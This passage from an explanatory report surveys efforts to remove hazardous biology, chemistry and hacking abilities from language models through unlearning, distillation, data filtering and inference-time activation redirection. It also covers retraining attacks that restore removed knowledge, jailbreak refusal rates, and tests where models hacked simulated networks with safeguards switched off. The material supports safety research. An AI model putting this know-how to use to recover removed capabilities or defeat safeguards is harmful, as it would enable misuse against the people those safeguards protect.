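Removing hazardous biology lowered accuracy most in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the overall score. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 85.8% after RMU alone and 68.2% after the full method, while accuracy on the other subjects differed by only a point. The deletion probably removed knowledge that ordinary and hazardous biology share. That loss may also partly explain why the hazardous answers returned more slowly than after RMU alone.

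### Rebuilding a network from its outputs

Lee and colleagues' method uses distillation, which means training one network to copy another's outputs. It doesn't require pretraining again on filtered data or using a mixture-of-experts model. The method builds on their oracle-matching experiment, in which a fresh network that had copied an oracle's outputs was slow to learn multiplication. Developers rarely have an oracle, so the method uses an unlearned model instead. An unlearned model's outputs barely show the unwanted skill, so a network that copies only those outputs has little chance to learn it. The copies relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data.

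Distilling into a completely fresh network is expensive, because the new network has to learn everything else again too. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, in a method they call UNDO. Its starting weights are

*θ*<sub>start</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

Here *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialize new networks, *α* sets how much of the old weights to discard, and *β* sets how strong the noise is. If both are 1, the network starts from scratch. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. The developer then trains the damaged network to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the tasks the developer wants to keep.

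More damage made the model more resistant to retraining but took longer to repair. An *α* of 0.2 was enough to slow the return of Korean, while multiplication and division needed about 0.55 for a meaningful benefit. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model pretrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That figure doesn't include pretraining the original model, so UNDO saves compute only for a developer who already has one. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the repair stage can use unlabelled text.

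Distillation can also pass on competence that the unlearned model still shows. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic model still solved some multiplication and division problems, and its distilled copy was less resistant to retraining than copies of models treated with other methods.

The results were weaker on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B by shrinking every weight by a quarter, with no added noise. Biology and cybersecurity knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

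### Knowledge is easier to label than skill

Most of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of a subject, such as medicine, virology or nuclear physics. Text on a subject usually has a distinctive vocabulary, which helps a classifier find it. Spanish and Korean text is even easier to identify. Lisp and arithmetic are closer to procedures. However, Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts Lisp code rather than whether it can write working programs, and Lee and colleagues' arithmetic model may have memorized its small multiplication table.

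None of the experiments tested the removal of a quick classification rule or common sense. O'Brien and colleagues used PIQA, the test of practical goals, only to check that filtering had left common sense intact. Filtering out common sense would have the same problem as using a forget set, since nobody could find all the text that teaches it.

Labelling can be difficult even within one subject. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, not necessarily those that make a model better at medicine. This mismatch is probably greater for a skill such as working out why an experiment failed. A model could learn much of that skill from chemistry lessons or programmers' discussions of faulty code, and a filter for hazardous biology would leave both in the training data.

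## Which hazardous capabilities can realistically be removed?

Because knowledge is easier to label than skill, what a developer can realistically remove depends on what a hazard draws on.

| What the hazard depends on | Example | Main obstacle to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, precise knowledge | How a particular virus mutates | An attacker can teach the model the facts or put them in the prompt |
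| A propensity | Toxicity, or willingness to comply with harmful requests | It needs little information, so a few examples can bring it out |
| A skill shared with legitimate work | Finding flaws in software | Ordinary programming probably teaches much of the same skill |
| Reasoning over supplied information | Combining several research papers into a plan | Most of the model's useful work relies on it |

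Most real hazards have several components. A cyber-attack, for example, takes knowledge of particular systems, programming skill and a model that complies with harmful requests. The evidence on removal is also uneven. Researchers have tested removing biological knowledge in controlled experiments, but the most direct evidence for hacking skill is a company's test of its own product.

### Rare facts in biology and chemistry

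Precise knowledge is the most realistic target. A model can't easily guess the result of a particular virology experiment, and few documents report it, so leaving those documents out of pretraining has a good chance of keeping the result out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, and their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. With their milder filter, they also replaced the dropped documents with ones that contained terms from the filter's list but that its classifier had judged safe. Those models therefore saw about as much science as they would have without filtering, which may have helped protect their knowledge of ordinary biology.

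Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering reduced the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. At that rate, a model that scored 55% on four-option questions, 30 points above guessing, would drop to 45% and still have most of the unwanted knowledge.

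There is less evidence for chemistry than for biology, because O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology and the 33% figure combines the fields. Chemistry may also be harder to filter, because a model could use general rules about how substances react to work out some procedures that none of its training documents describe. An experiment that filtered each field separately could test this inference.

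Once the weights are public, how long the protection lasts depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material may be harder to get than computing power, and cite the cost of creating the WMDP benchmark. But that money paid experts to write exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. They retrained their own models mainly on scientific papers, which are much cheaper to collect. Truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble, but O'Brien and colleagues accept that nobody knows how the effort of collecting it relates to how well it works.

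### Why toxicity may be different

Filtering has worked less well against propensities. In two 2025 studies, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (not the group behind WMDP) trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that, after safety fine-tuning, some of these models were easier to attack with certain kinds of prompt than models given the same fine-tuning but trained on unfiltered data. Maini's and Li's groups both suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

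O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models. The models trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered data. They also produced the unwanted behaviour when a prompt contained examples of it.

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the two kinds of target differ. In their account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't acquire it. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, so they can emerge from ordinary text. If they are right, the idea that a model must understand harm to resist it applies only to such propensities.

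The hypothesis is plausible because a propensity takes little information to describe. A model trained on ordinary novels and arguments already has the vocabulary for an insult, and a few examples in a prompt show it what to write. Those examples couldn't supply all the knowledge in a field like virology.

However, O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether their biology models could answer questions correctly, while the studies of toxic data tested whether models would behave badly under attack. A model that lacks knowledge of virology might be just as likely to comply with a dangerous request, but give a poor answer. The contrast may therefore come partly from the choice of test. A better experiment would filter hazardous biology and toxic text out of the same pretraining data, then measure both knowledge and compliance under the same attacks.

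Refusal training worked on Rathi and Radford's models, which were trained on filtered data. This counts against the broad claim that models must be trained on harmful material to resist it. But a model only needs to recognize a subject to refuse it, and resisting a manipulative request may take more understanding of what the person is trying to do.

Pretraining data can influence propensities even if filtering doesn't remove them. OpenAI lists changes to the composition of its pretraining data and to reinforcement learning among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra, so the contribution of the data is unclear. Fine-tuning can also shift propensities, but Atil and colleagues, who used it to reduce toxicity, were far from removing it.

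### Finding flaws in software

Researchers can lower a model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with removable experts, three models' scores stayed low even after further fine-tuning. These scores are not enough to conclude that the models lost most of their ability to attack computer systems.

Multiple-choice questions can't establish whether a model has lost the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Finding a new flaw requires reading unfamiliar code and noticing a mistake that nobody has described before. Turning the flaw into a working attack then takes many attempts, each based on what went wrong in the last. A model could forget the name of a well-known attack and still do much of this work.

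*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. The network has strong security controls and no weakness planted for the model to find. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April.

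According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore measures the competence in the model's weights and doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the deployed version against a defended company.

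Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar jump on 226 challenges that use real systems, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. None of these models had gone through unlearning, so the tests don't show how much of the skill a developer could remove. But a model would have to fail tests like these after unlearning before anyone could call its hacking ability gone.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has come closest to running such an experiment. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning but kept general programming tasks.

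In a test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot gave two versions of the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version had to write an attack that made the software run code of the attacker's choice. Within three attempts, the version trained on the cybersecurity data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version, trained without it, succeeded on 81.0%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate but left most of the skill.

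The gap may also come from very few tasks. The two percentages match 19 and 17 successes out of 21, so if the benchmark has only 21 tasks, the versions differ by two tasks. The benchmark is Moonshot's own, and nobody outside the company can check the result.

The filtering also began partway through training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier writes that the company removed the data from mid-training (a late phase of pretraining) and reinforcement learning. The model presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security earlier, so the 81.0% could come from that knowledge, from ordinary programming skill, or from both. A stricter test would be to pretrain a model without security text and give it the same tasks.

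Kimi K3's test results are weak evidence that hacking skill can lag behind other abilities. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41, TechInformed reports. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is unusually uncertain because it comes from this one benchmark.

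The reason for the weakness is unknown. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from one of Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests this could explain it. If the outputs contained little hacking, a model trained on them would have had little chance to learn it, as in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments. But this explanation depends on an allegation, and there could be other reasons.

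The ability to find security flaws is likely to be hard to remove, because programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Text that teaches careful repair therefore also teaches part of an attacker's work. Developers could probably filter out step-by-step accounts of attacks, or particular facts about critical systems, but to remove the ability to find flaws they would have to decide which parts of ordinary programming a model should do badly.

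### Reasoning about information in the prompt

Removing the ability to reason about supplied information is even less realistic. A model that can summarize a new paper on plant viruses can apply the same reading skill to a more dangerous paper. Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and so could Merullo and colleagues' edited model.

Circuit breaking can disrupt a model's processing of a chosen subject, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Nothing in the experiments suggests a way to make a model bad at reasoning about hazardous material in general while keeping it good at reasoning about everything else. A developer who controls access to the model can restrict the information instead. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. This doesn't work for models with published weights, because anyone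 can connect them to any database.

### Does missing knowledge still matter when a model can search?

Researchers disagree about how useful filtering is when a model can look up the missing information. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has written publicly that the company considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. Others who share this doubt give three main arguments.

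The simplest objection to filtering hazardous facts out of training data is that a model with a search engine can look them up. A developer would have to stop the model from searching for dangerous material or using what it finds, through training or monitoring. Sceptics argue that if those safeguards work, they would also stop a model that already knew the facts, so filtering adds nothing.

Sceptics also doubt that removing knowledge will keep working as models improve. People worked out every existing dangerous technology from more basic knowledge, so a model that reasons well enough could do the same. The only sure way to prevent this would be to weaken the model's general reasoning or remove most of its knowledge of chemistry and biology. The third objection is that filtering would make models less useful to legitimate users, such as biologists working on vaccines, who need much of the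 knowledge that a filter would remove.

Supporters of filtering reply that the case against it rests partly on unpublished work. They want to know how precise Anthropic's filter was, whether the company replaced the dropped documents with harmless biology, and whether it measured the damage with textbook questions or practical tasks. They also argue that sceptics judge filtering as a complete solution, when it is meant to be one safeguard among several.

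Filtering is redundant only if the other safeguards are close to perfect. If monitoring stops 90% of harmful requests and filtering makes half of the remaining answers useless, the share of harmful requests that succeed falls from 10% to 5%. The benefit would be smaller if the people who get past the monitoring also tend to know which papers to put in the prompt, which seems likely.

Supporters of removing hazardous knowledge argue that a model would find it far harder to reconstruct a technology than to recall it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and GPT-6 Astra found routes into a network that nobody had put there deliberately. But unlike mathematics, much of biology consists of measurements that reasoning cannot replace. A model is therefore more likely to reconstruct a chemical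 principle than the result of an experiment it has never read about.

The objection that filtering pretraining data hurts legitimate users is the easiest to answer, at least for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could pretrain one model on filtered data for most people, then train a copy on the withheld material and give only registered specialists access to it. Filtered models learn the missing subject quickly, which helps attackers who retrain them but would save the developer money here.

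Filtering training data matters most for models with published weights, but it is also least sufficient for them. No company can monitor how people use these models, so missing knowledge may be the only protection left after someone has trained away the refusals. But anyone can supply that knowledge by adding a search tool or retraining the model. One researcher argued in 2025 that search gives an attacker little extra help, since a person could read the same documents without a model. The researcher has since abandoned that argument, because models now carry out long projects and greatly help even people who already know the subject. The same researcher now thinks that filtering alone isn't enough for open models and wants developers to invest in making them resist retraining.

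No published experiment appears to settle the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues put the right abstract in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find it. A model that knows little virology might search for the wrong terms or fail to see which result matters. To measure how much this slows an attacker, researchers would have to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search engine and compare them on a long, harmless task that requires the knowledge that was filtered out.

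### What developers do now

Companies that keep their weights private mostly leave hazardous capabilities in the model and control their use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber-attack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also watches for patterns across conversations. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests and the company monitors more of the user's history.

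These controls guard a serious competence. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Researchers are also developing ways to suppress knowledge while a model runs. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, sort the unwanted texts into topics and record the average activation for each. A small separate model then compares every question with these topics. If the question is close enough to one of them, the system changes the main model's activation *h* at one layer to

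*h*′ = (*h* − *αv*) × ‖*h*‖ / ‖*h* − *αv*‖

Here *v* is the direction associated with the topic, minus what it shares with material the model should keep, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The final factor restores the activation's original length. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *αv* is (3, 0), the subtraction gives (0, 4) and the rescaling gives (0, 5), which has the same length as (3, 4).

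When Turani and colleagues kept the topic check but instructed the model to refuse instead of changing the activation, the forgetting score fell from 0.68 to 0.13 on a set of invented authors. That score depends on the probability the model assigns to the forgotten answers, which a refusal hardly affects. The activation-based method also resisted seven families of jailbreak, but the researchers acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights.

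Developers who publish weights have begun to filter training data. OpenAI says in its documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other large developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

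Moonshot's comparison is a rare exception, although the company aims only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to remove hacking ability altogether. According to Maier, Moonshot justifies releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by stating that the model is less capable at hacking than private models that have been available for at least three months.

A limit defined this way rises as the best models improve. One generation of OpenAI's models never broke into AISI's hardest network and the next did so every time, so a developer following Moonshot's rule could soon publish a model that does the same. AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the best private ones and, according to The Decoder, has warned that their growing cyber capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company can tighten a private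 model's safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.
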